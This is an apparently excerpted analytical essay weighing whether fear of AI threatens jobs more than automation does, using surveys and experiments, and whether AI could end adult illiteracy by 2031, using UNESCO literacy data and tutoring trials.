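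Fear could still keep some people from trying AI. Fortune (2026), reporting on a poll of American workers, described fear for one's job as one of the minor reasons for not using AI at work. Avoiding AI might harm them, but the higher layoff rate that Gallup found among people who rarely use it doesn't prove that.

Becoming good at using AI may reduce the fear, which would support Ng's advice. The Boston Fed researchers estimated that workers who strongly agreed that AI had made them more productive had a 6% chance of worrying about their job, compared with 21% for workers who neither agreed nor disagreed. But the chance was also about 6% for workers who strongly disagreed, probably because their jobs have little use for AI.

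### What worry does to people at work

The best evidence that fear does damage comes from Gallup, which surveys the same workers repeatedly. Makridis compared each worker's answers when they thought their job was at least somewhat likely to disappear with their answers when they didn't. When workers were afraid, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower and their burnout 0.18 higher. Both differences are modest relative to the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread. Workers were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be looking for another job when they were afraid.

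Comparing each person with herself rules out the possibility that gloomy people give gloomy answers to everything, but a change at work could still cause both the fear and the low spirits. If a company lays off half a department and brings in AI, the remaining staff may become more afraid and less engaged, and they would have lost some enthusiasm even if nobody had mentioned AI.

How employers treat people also seems to matter. Workers who strongly agree that their organisation cares about their wellbeing are 6 to 7 percentage points less likely to expect to lose their job to technology. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) links a one-standard-deviation improvement in workplace practices to 13% to 24% lower odds of seeing a greater risk. People who feel secure may rate their employer more kindly, and good employers may be less likely to replace anyone. But if managers do influence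 fear this much, public forecasts are only part of the cause.

Fear can also make workers less cooperative. In an online experiment, *Labor as Capital* found that workers who learned that employers might use surveillance data to train AI models became less willing to document their work and more likely to say they would evade monitoring. This may slow the company down, but it could protect the worker. Ng thinks people stay valuable because they know things AI does not, so a worker who agrees with him has good reason not to write those things down.

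### Managers who cut jobs because of what AI might do

Fear could reduce jobs most directly by influencing the people who hire. Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025), in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, tested this with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain in November 2025. Each manager watched one of three two-minute videos, which summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, summarised evidence that it displaces workers, or gave neutral facts about AI companies.

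Managers who saw the video about displacement wanted less AI and fewer staff. Their intention to adopt or promote AI fell by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and their staffing intentions fell by 0.2. This means 58% of them planned for less staff than the average manager who saw the neutral video, compared with the 50% expected if the video had no effect. The effect was larger among managers who had been expecting to hire. The video about productivity made no significant difference on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI.

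This experiment provides the clearest evidence that alarming news about jobs can itself reduce hiring, but it measured only intentions, which the managers reported minutes after the video. Merritt and colleagues can't explain why staffing intentions fell, since the beliefs they measured don't account for it. Perhaps some managers concluded that it was a bad time to change anything.

*Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025), an experiment that followed up on what employers did, found no such effect. The researchers surveyed German tax advisers, who run firms with many office staff, and showed some of them official estimates of what share of core tasks software could do in four occupations, from 57% for auditors to 100% for tax clerks. Most of the employers had guessed lower. Those who saw the estimates then expected higher revenue and profits but barely higher wages, planned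 more training and were more open to using AI. They didn't change their plans to hire or dismiss people, and the researchers found no change in vacancies when they matched the firms to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements.

Tax firms may be unusually unlikely to cut jobs after such news. They have struggled to find clerks for years, and because a national schedule largely fixes their fees, they gain more from serving extra clients than from cutting prices. The information was also about tasks, whereas the managers' video was about workers losing jobs. Even so, employers who learned that software could do everything their clerks do kept hiring clerks, so information about AI's abilities doesn't always lead to job cuts.

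Outside experiments, some companies cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do, as Block probably did in part. If AI does less than they expected, these workers will have lost their jobs because of a mistaken forecast.

But executives like Block's Jack Dorsey are hopeful about AI rather than afraid of it, and Block's investors seem to have shared that hope. Ng's complaint about exaggerated claims applies here, because a company that believes them may dismiss people too soon. The headline that fear is the biggest threat to jobs fits less well. A chief executive who is too confident in AI can do more damage to jobs than a worker who is too afraid of it, because the executive can cut thousands of jobs at once.

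### Worried voters and bad laws

Li said fear doesn't help policymakers make rational policy, and Ng expected it to produce poor regulation. Experiments show that worry changes what people want from government. In Golin and Rauh's study, some people learned that their risk of losing their job was at least 50 percentage points higher than they had thought. They wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, more than twice as large. Bad news also increased support for government-funded retraining, but it made people less likely to say they would vote in the next presidential election, which would weaken the news's effect on policy.

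People's views also change for reasons other than fear. Haslberger and colleagues found that the British participants who used generative AI became more supportive of progressive social policy, even though they felt no more at risk than before.

None of this shows that fear leads to bad laws. Whether higher taxes or a basic income would be a mistake depends partly on one's politics and partly on whether large job losses are coming. Retraining would be useful even if AI displaced only a few people. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reports strong public support in Britain for government-backed retraining and tighter regulation.

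A halt to useful technology would be a better example of the harm Ng has in mind. Axios' *Most lower-wage workers think AI threatens their jobs* (2026) reports that 70% of polled Americans earning under $50,000 a year would halt work on AI that threatened large numbers of jobs. Counting a law that imposed such a halt as damage from fear would require evidence that legislators passed it because of worries about jobs and that it did more harm than good.

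### The worry may be justified

If people are right to worry, as Hinton says, the fear may be doing some good. Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out", because job advertisements and layoffs in exposed occupations have shown no statistically significant response to AI. But in their estimates, a ten-point rise in an occupation's predicted AI use went with an increase of 0.14 percentage points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month, and the margin of error allows for an increase of up to 0.37 points. The usual monthly rate is about 1.1%, so the data can't rule out that AI has raised it by a third in such occupations.

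Hartley and colleagues studied job advertisements only up to February 2025 and unemployment figures up to late 2025, whereas workers were asked about the two years ahead. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the workers' expectations are wrong or just haven't come true yet.

Workers' fears match the evidence to some extent. People in occupations more exposed to AI put their risk of losing their job to it at 21% on average, compared with 16% in less exposed ones. AI mostly does office work, and *What is Work For?* (2026) found that 40% of white-collar workers thought AI was at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers.

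But a 5-point gap between more and less exposed occupations is small, and some of the most worried people don't seem to be the most exposed. In the Boston Fed survey, worry was most common in consumer services, at 23%, and leisure services, at 21%. The survey covered only about 1,300 households, so figures for single industries are rough. Still, a hotel worker who gives up on her trade because of chatbots may be making the mistake Ng warns about, and an office clerk who isn't worried may be underestimating the risk.

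The German experiments suggest that many people underestimate how much of their work a machine could do. That doesn't mean they should be more afraid, since German firms still can't find enough tax clerks, even though software can do 100% of a tax clerk's core tasks on the official measure. The most useful warning would include how likely people are to lose their job and what they could do about it, and they can't learn either from the share of their tasks that could be automated.

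### Comparing fear with automation

These studies can't show whether fear threatens jobs more than automation does, because none of them measures both in the same unit. Gallup measures engagement and burnout, the experiments mostly measure intentions, and the payroll researchers count jobs. To work out how many lost jobs are equivalent to 0.2 standard deviations of engagement, someone would first have to estimate how much each harms the people concerned.

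One way to compare the damage from fear with the damage from AI is to estimate both roughly in dollars. Suppose 500,000 Americans lose their jobs to AI in a year, about the number that finance chiefs planned for 2026, and each loses $50,000 in pay, for a total of $25 billion. Suppose also that 18% of 125 million workers, or 22.5 million people, fear for their jobs. Fear would then have to cost each of them about $1,100 a year to do as much financial damage as automation.

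That isn't an absurd amount. A frightened worker might turn down a course that would have raised her pay, or stay in a bad job because she doubts she could find another. Hartley and colleagues also cite research showing that people spend less when they expect to lose their job, whether or not they later lose it. They keep the money, but shops and restaurants lose sales, and some of their staff may lose hours or jobs. However, fear might also lead a worker to take a course she would otherwise have skipped and end up better paid.

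The calculation leaves out young people whom employers never hired, which makes automation look less harmful than it is. It also assumes that the two kinds of harm are separate. If an employer replaces half a team with AI and the other half become anxious, their anxiety is harm from automation as well as from fear. Counting it only as fear would bias the comparison in favour of SAMAA TV's headline.

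## Whether AI could help end illiteracy in five years

Li's hope that AI could help end illiteracy in about five years is easier to test than the panel's claims about jobs, because the United Nations has for decades counted the people who can't read. Five years from the keynote is August 2031.

### Who cannot read

UNESCO counts people as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short, simple sentence about their everyday life. UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million people aged 15 or over could not do this in 2024, and that two-thirds of them were women. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Literacy Day, 8 September 2026* still uses that figure. But the UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2025 Goal 4* gives 754 million for the same year, so the count is uncertain by at least 15 million.

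The same UN report gives literacy rates by region and age for 2024:

| Region | Literate adults (15 and over) | Literate young people (15 to 24) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 88% | 93% |
| Europe and Northern America | above 98% | above 99% |
| Central and Southern Asia | 77% | 94% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 69% | 79% |
| Oceania without Australia and New Zealand | 67% | 73% |

Ten countries are home to 60% of the people who can't read, or 441 million people, according to a UNESCO fact sheet cited in Light of Truth's *International Literacy Day* (2025).

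Literacy can differ more between generations than between regions. In India, 90% of women aged 15 to 19 could read in 2020–21, but only 46% of women aged 45 to 49 could, according to the United Nations' *Literacy for empowerment and transformation* (2024). In Sierra Leone the figures were 74% and 14%. Worldwide, 89 million of the 765 million people who couldn't read in 2022 were under 25. The other 676 million, or 88%, were past the age when most people leave education.

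These figures are rougher than they look. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026) explains that some countries give people a short test, while others just ask whether they can read. In Ecuador, the official literacy rate was about 89%, but only 28% of adults reached the minimum level of proficiency when researchers gave them a proper reading test. That test required much more than reading one sentence, so most of those who fell short were not illiterate in UNESCO's sense, though they might still have struggled with a job application or the instructions on a medicine bottle.

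Rich countries have the same problem. *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026) reports that 28% of American adults are functionally illiterate, up from 18% just over a decade ago. These adults struggle with routine written tasks such as forms. The world could therefore end illiteracy by UNESCO's definition and still have hundreds of millions of adults who read badly.

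### The pace so far

Li didn't say how low the illiteracy rate would have to fall to count as ending illiteracy. Zero is too strict, since some people have disabilities that prevent them from learning to read. When Cuba declared itself free of illiteracy in 1961, about 4% of its people still couldn't read, by its government's count. A reasonable looser test is an illiteracy rate of at most 5% among adults, which Latin America and the Caribbean had reached by 2022.

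Progress towards either target has been slow. In 2016 there were 750 million illiterate adults, according to the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Literacy Rates Continue to Rise from One Generation to the Next*. If there were 739 million in 2024, the number fell by about 1.4 million a year.

The share of adults who can't read has fallen more steadily than the number, because the adult population has grown. The World Bank's *Literacy Rate, Adult Total for the World* (2025), which uses UNESCO's data, shows literacy rising from 86.98% in 2020 to 87.74% in 2024. Illiteracy therefore fell from 13.0% of adults to 12.3%, an average of 0.19 percentage points a year.

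The table compares this pace with the pace Li's headline would require. It assumes that the recent pace continued from 2024 to 2026, that the remaining illiteracy would have to end in the following five years, and that the world has about 6 billion adults.

| Measure of illiteracy | Recent fall per year | Fall per year to reach 5% by 2031 | Fall per year to reach zero by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of adults | 1.4 million | 87 million | 147 million |
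| Share of adults | 0.19 points | 1.4 points | 2.4 points |

To reach 5% in five years, illiteracy would have to fall about 60 times as fast as before if measured by the number of illiterate adults, or 7 times as fast if measured by their share of the adult population. The share is the fairer comparison, because literacy programmes don't control population growth. At the recent pace, illiteracy would fall to 5% of adults in about 2062 and to zero in about 2089.

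The figure of 1.4 million a year comes from comparing two estimates that UNESCO made at different times. UNESCO revises its older figures, so the true pace may have been different. The most favourable comparison, between the 765 million reported for 2022 and the 739 million for 2024, gives a fall of 13 million a year. Even that is less than a tenth of the pace needed to reach zero by 2031.

Progress has also slowed. In the decades before 2015, adult literacy rose by an average of five percentage points every ten years, according to UN News' *Spread of literacy among women highlighted in UNESCO anniversary global review*. That is more than twice the recent rate. Some slowing is natural, because the people who are easiest to reach learn first. Governments promised to halve adult illiteracy between 2000 and 2015, an easier target than Li's, and most countries missed it.

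Even if AI taught everyone to read by 2031, the data might not show it yet. National censuses, one of the main sources of literacy data, usually take place every ten years, and household surveys every two to five, according to Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, a presentation from UNESCO's statistics institute. Only 112 countries, just over half, had any adult literacy data for 2015 to 2024. Coverage is better in the regions with the most illiteracy, at over 70% of countries in both sub-Saharan Africa and Central and Southern Asia. Still, many governments would have to carry out new surveys to confirm the result.

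### Children in school and adults who have left it

Most talk about AI in education concerns schools, but better schools would do little to reduce adult illiteracy by 2031. In 2022, 89 million people aged 15 to 24 couldn't read. That is about 9 million for each year of age, so roughly 9 million people turn 15 each year unable to read. Even if AI made every school in the world succeed from tomorrow, it could reduce the number of illiterate adults in 2031 by at most about 45 million, leaving nearly 700 million.

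Over several decades, schools matter much more. Literacy has risen, probably mainly because literate young people gradually replace older people who never went to school. In Central and Southern Asia, much of this change has already happened among the young, whose literacy rate rose from 74% in 2000 to 93% in 2022.

But schools are not improving everywhere. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) estimates that 273 million children and young people were out of school in 2024, and the number had risen for seven years in a row. Attending school doesn't guarantee learning to read. Only 58% of children reached minimum proficiency in reading by the end of primary school in 2019. In 57 countries with comparable data, the share fell from 59% in 2012 to 47% in 2022, according to *SG Progress Report 2026* (2026), a UN report on the development goals.

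Adults would have to learn mostly outside school, but very few take part in organised learning. Only 3% of people aged 25 to 54 worldwide had recently taken part in any education or training, including literacy classes and courses at work. In Central and Southern Asia, the figure for people aged 25 to 64 was below 1%. Participation has not risen since 2000, either among people aged 25 to 54 or among older people. The UK National Commission for UNESCO's *International cooperation for universal literacy* (2024) attributes the lack of progress to the low priority most governments give adult literacy programmes.

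This could be an argument for AI or against it, depending on why adults don't learn. If nobody offers them a class, an AI tutor on a phone could reach people whom governments have ignored. But if they have no time or see little use in learning, an AI tutor will have the same difficulty as a human one.

### What trials of AI and tutoring suggest

The best-known evidence for Hinton's claim that children learn about twice as fast with a tutor is a 1984 paper by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. As Buntz recounts, students with their own tutor scored two standard deviations above those taught in a class, so the average tutored student did better than 98% of the class. Bloom's tutors also used mastery learning, which requires students to show they understand one unit before starting the next, so one-to-one tutoring may not explain the whole gain.

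Later experiments found much smaller gains. In 2020 Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan reviewed 96 randomized trials of tutoring. None matched Bloom's result, and the average gain was 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of 64% of it.

Hinton's remark was about speed, however, and a smaller gain than Bloom's may be enough to support it. According to the United Nations report, an eight-point drop on an international reading test for fourth-grade pupils equals about a fifth of what children learn in a school year. Pupils therefore normally gain about 40 points a year, or 0.4 standard deviations, since one standard deviation on the test is 100 points. If tutoring adds another 0.37 standard deviations over the year, they gain 0.77, or 1.9 times the usual gain.

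So "about twice as fast" fairly describes the average trial, if pupils had tutoring for a whole year and would otherwise have learned at the usual rate for ten-year-olds. Younger children improve faster in a normal year, so the same effect of 0.37 would speed up their learning by less. Bloom's result would mean learning six times as fast, which Hinton didn't claim.

These trials are much weaker evidence about AI tutors for adults who can't read, because all 96 tested tutoring by people. A human tutor can notice that a child is bored or guessing, and a child may try harder for someone who turns up every week. Software would have to do some of this, or make up for it by being available at any hour.

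A large randomized trial shows how AI can make students seem to be learning when they aren't. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-written hints, and some with no AI. The table compares each AI group's results with those of the group without AI, as Buntz reports them.

| AI tool | Practice problems solved | Later exam without AI |
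|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | no difference |

The ordinary chatbot would give students the answer, so they could finish a problem without learning how to solve it. The hints prevented that harm, but even a huge improvement on practice problems didn't lead to better exam results. Tests of an AI reading tutor should therefore measure what learners can read without it.

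The trial tested one subject, its students could already read, and it used a model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since surpassed. A newer model might give better hints, and a beginner with no teacher might gain more from the same software than a student who already has good lessons. In poor countries, many pupils lack a trained teacher. Only about six in ten teachers in sub-Saharan Africa meet their country's minimum standard, according to the UN Statistics Division. An AI tutor could improve on what children there have now without being as good as Bloom's tutors.

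But none of this is evidence about adults. A trial that tested Li's hope would recruit adults who can't read, randomly assign half of them an AI tutor for several months, and then ask everyone to read a short, unfamiliar passage. It would also have to report how many people dropped out, because an app that only one adult in ten kept using would not end illiteracy, even if it worked well for those who did.

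### Power, phones and languages

An AI tutor needs electricity, and 655 million people had none at home in 2024. The number fell by only 11.5 million that year. People without power at home can't always use a school or public building instead. In the world's poorest countries, more than half of primary schools have no power and around three-quarters have no computers or internet connection for teaching.

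Phones are much more common. *SG Progress Report 2026* says 87% of men and 78% of women owned one in 2025. Women made up 63% of people without a phone and, according to the UN, 63% of people who can't read. These aren't necessarily the same women, but poverty probably keeps many of them from owning a phone or learning to read. The ownership figures also include basic phones that can't run an app, and a family may share one phone, which the husband takes to work.

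Many phone owners have no internet connection. ProLiteracy (2024), an adult-literacy organisation, reports that 53% of people in developing countries lacked internet access, compared with 13% elsewhere. A small AI model stored on the phone could work offline if the phone were powerful enough. This is a practical reason to care about the open-weight models Ng defended at Ai4. A charity could adapt such a model to a local language and copy it onto thousands of phones without paying a company for every lesson.

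Language may be a harder problem than hardware. People learn to read most easily in a language they already speak, and many of those who can't read speak languages with few books, websites or recordings, which AI developers need in large amounts to train their models. A reading tutor also has to judge whether a learner reading aloud got the word right. If the software fails to recognize a word she read correctly in her local accent, it will correct a mistake she didn't make, and as a beginner she has no way of knowing that the software is wrong.

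Many learners would also need someone to show them how to use the tutor. In surveys from 2014 to 2019, only 3% of people in low-income countries had ever sent an email with an attachment. Phones have spread since then, and talking to a machine is easier than attaching a file. But the United Nations report lists human contact among the things learners need, along with devices and an internet connection, based on what countries learned from distance teaching during the COVID-19 pandemic.

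The pandemic also showed the risk of relying on technology when schools close. Children missed an average of 20 weeks of school, and many governments turned to distance lessons. In low- and middle-income countries, the estimated share of ten-year-olds who couldn't read a simple text rose from about 57% in 2019 to 70% in 2022. This wasn't a fair test of a good AI tutor, because the lessons had nothing like today's AI and many children never received them, but it does show what happens when technology doesn't reach the people who need it.

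War interrupts lessons of every kind. The UN Statistics Division lists conflict, poverty and the number of languages among the reasons why several countries struggle to expand literacy teaching. A refugee who has to leave her school can take a phone with her, but she still needs somewhere to charge it and somewhere safe to study.

### Time and the wish to learn

Li called motivation the most important word in education, and Buntz quotes her as saying that teachers are most afraid of a student who doesn't want to learn. But Li had in mind students who might let AI do their work for them. An adult who can't read may have missed school because her parents couldn't pay for it or kept her at home to work, and neither reason means she didn't want to learn.

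She may still have good reasons not to start now. A 50-year-old farmer who has always managed without reading has to give up an hour of work or rest every day, and the benefit may seem small if little around her is in writing. A parent who wants to follow a child's schoolwork, or a trader who suspects her suppliers are cheating her, has more to gain. Programmes that teach people to read what they already care about may do better than a general course, and AI could help by writing practice texts about each learner's crops or customers.

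AI can also make reading less useful. A phone that reads a letter aloud and takes down a spoken reply solves the farmer's immediate problem without teaching her to read. The United Nations report warns that AI, voice recognition and automatic dictation could discourage people from improving their reading. Something similar happened to the Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot, but the farmer has no exam to pass and may be content to rely on the phone.

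If so, AI could do a lot of good for people who can't read while slowing the fall in illiteracy. Someone who can ask a phone what a medicine is for is better off today, and it would be cruel to withhold the tool to give them a reason to study. But they would depend on a working phone and on software that might misread the label. UNESCO would also still count them as illiterate, so this benefit would not help make Li's headline true.

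New readers can lose the skill if they don't use it, and the United Nations report describes literacy as something that can regress during a person's life. A five-year campaign would therefore need to leave people with things to read, or some of them would be illiterate again within a few years of its end.

### The best case for speed

The strongest argument for Li's timetable is that learning to read a simple sentence takes less than five years. An adult who needed 300 hours of practice would finish in ten months at an hour a day. Literacy has risen slowly because so few adults are being taught, and teaching more of them has required more teachers. If software could do most of the teaching, hundreds of millions of people could learn at the same time, and past trends would be a poor guide to how fast literacy could rise.

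Voice now makes it possible for AI to teach people who can't read. They had little use for a chatbot that communicated in writing, but one that speaks and listens can explain what sound a letter makes, ask the learner to read a word, and repeat the lesson as often as she likes. Adults who would be ashamed to struggle in front of their neighbours might find this easier than a class. Someone with only a basic phone could call the tutor and follow along in a printed booklet.

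Rich countries could afford to pay for the teaching if lending each learner a phone, running the tutor and paying a local helper cost $50 a person. At that price, teaching 736 million people would cost about $37 billion, or $7.4 billion a year for five years. All foreign aid for education comes to roughly $17 billion a year, based on figures from the UN Statistics Division, so donors would have to increase it by more than two-fifths. The $50 is an assumption, and the cost would be several times higher if many learners needed a new smartphone, a solar charger and regular visits from a teacher.

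A mass campaign can also reduce illiteracy much faster than the world's recent average. In 1961 Cuba sent well over 100,000 volunteers to teach people to read, many of them teenagers who lived with the families they taught. The government reported that illiteracy fell from more than 20% to about 4% within the year. But Cuba was a small country with one main language and a government that could close schools to free up the volunteers. For Li's headline to come true, dozens of countries, some of them at war, would need similar campaigns at once. Cuba's success also depended more on people than on teaching materials.

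But 60% of illiterate adults live in ten countries, so a few governments could make a large difference. Central and Southern Asia looks like the most promising region. The share of its schools with electricity has risen by more than 30 percentage points since 2015, to over 80%, and school internet access has also grown strongly. Most young people there can read, so many illiterate adults probably live with someone who could help them use the software.

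Even with these advantages, it is very unlikely that 95% of the world's adults will be able to read by 2031. AI developers would need to have good reading tutors in many languages with few speakers almost immediately, and governments would need to start enrolling tens of millions of adults a year. Li's more modest claim, that AI can be a useful tool for reducing illiteracy, is plausible and well worth testing.

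Literacy among 15- to 24-year-olds is much closer to 95%. It rose from 91% in 2015 to 93% in 2024, and at that pace it would be between 94% and 95% in 2031. A little help from AI in schools might take it past 95%. In sub-Saharan Africa, however, youth literacy rose from 75% to 79% over the same period, and at that pace nearly one in five young people there would still be unable to read in 2031.
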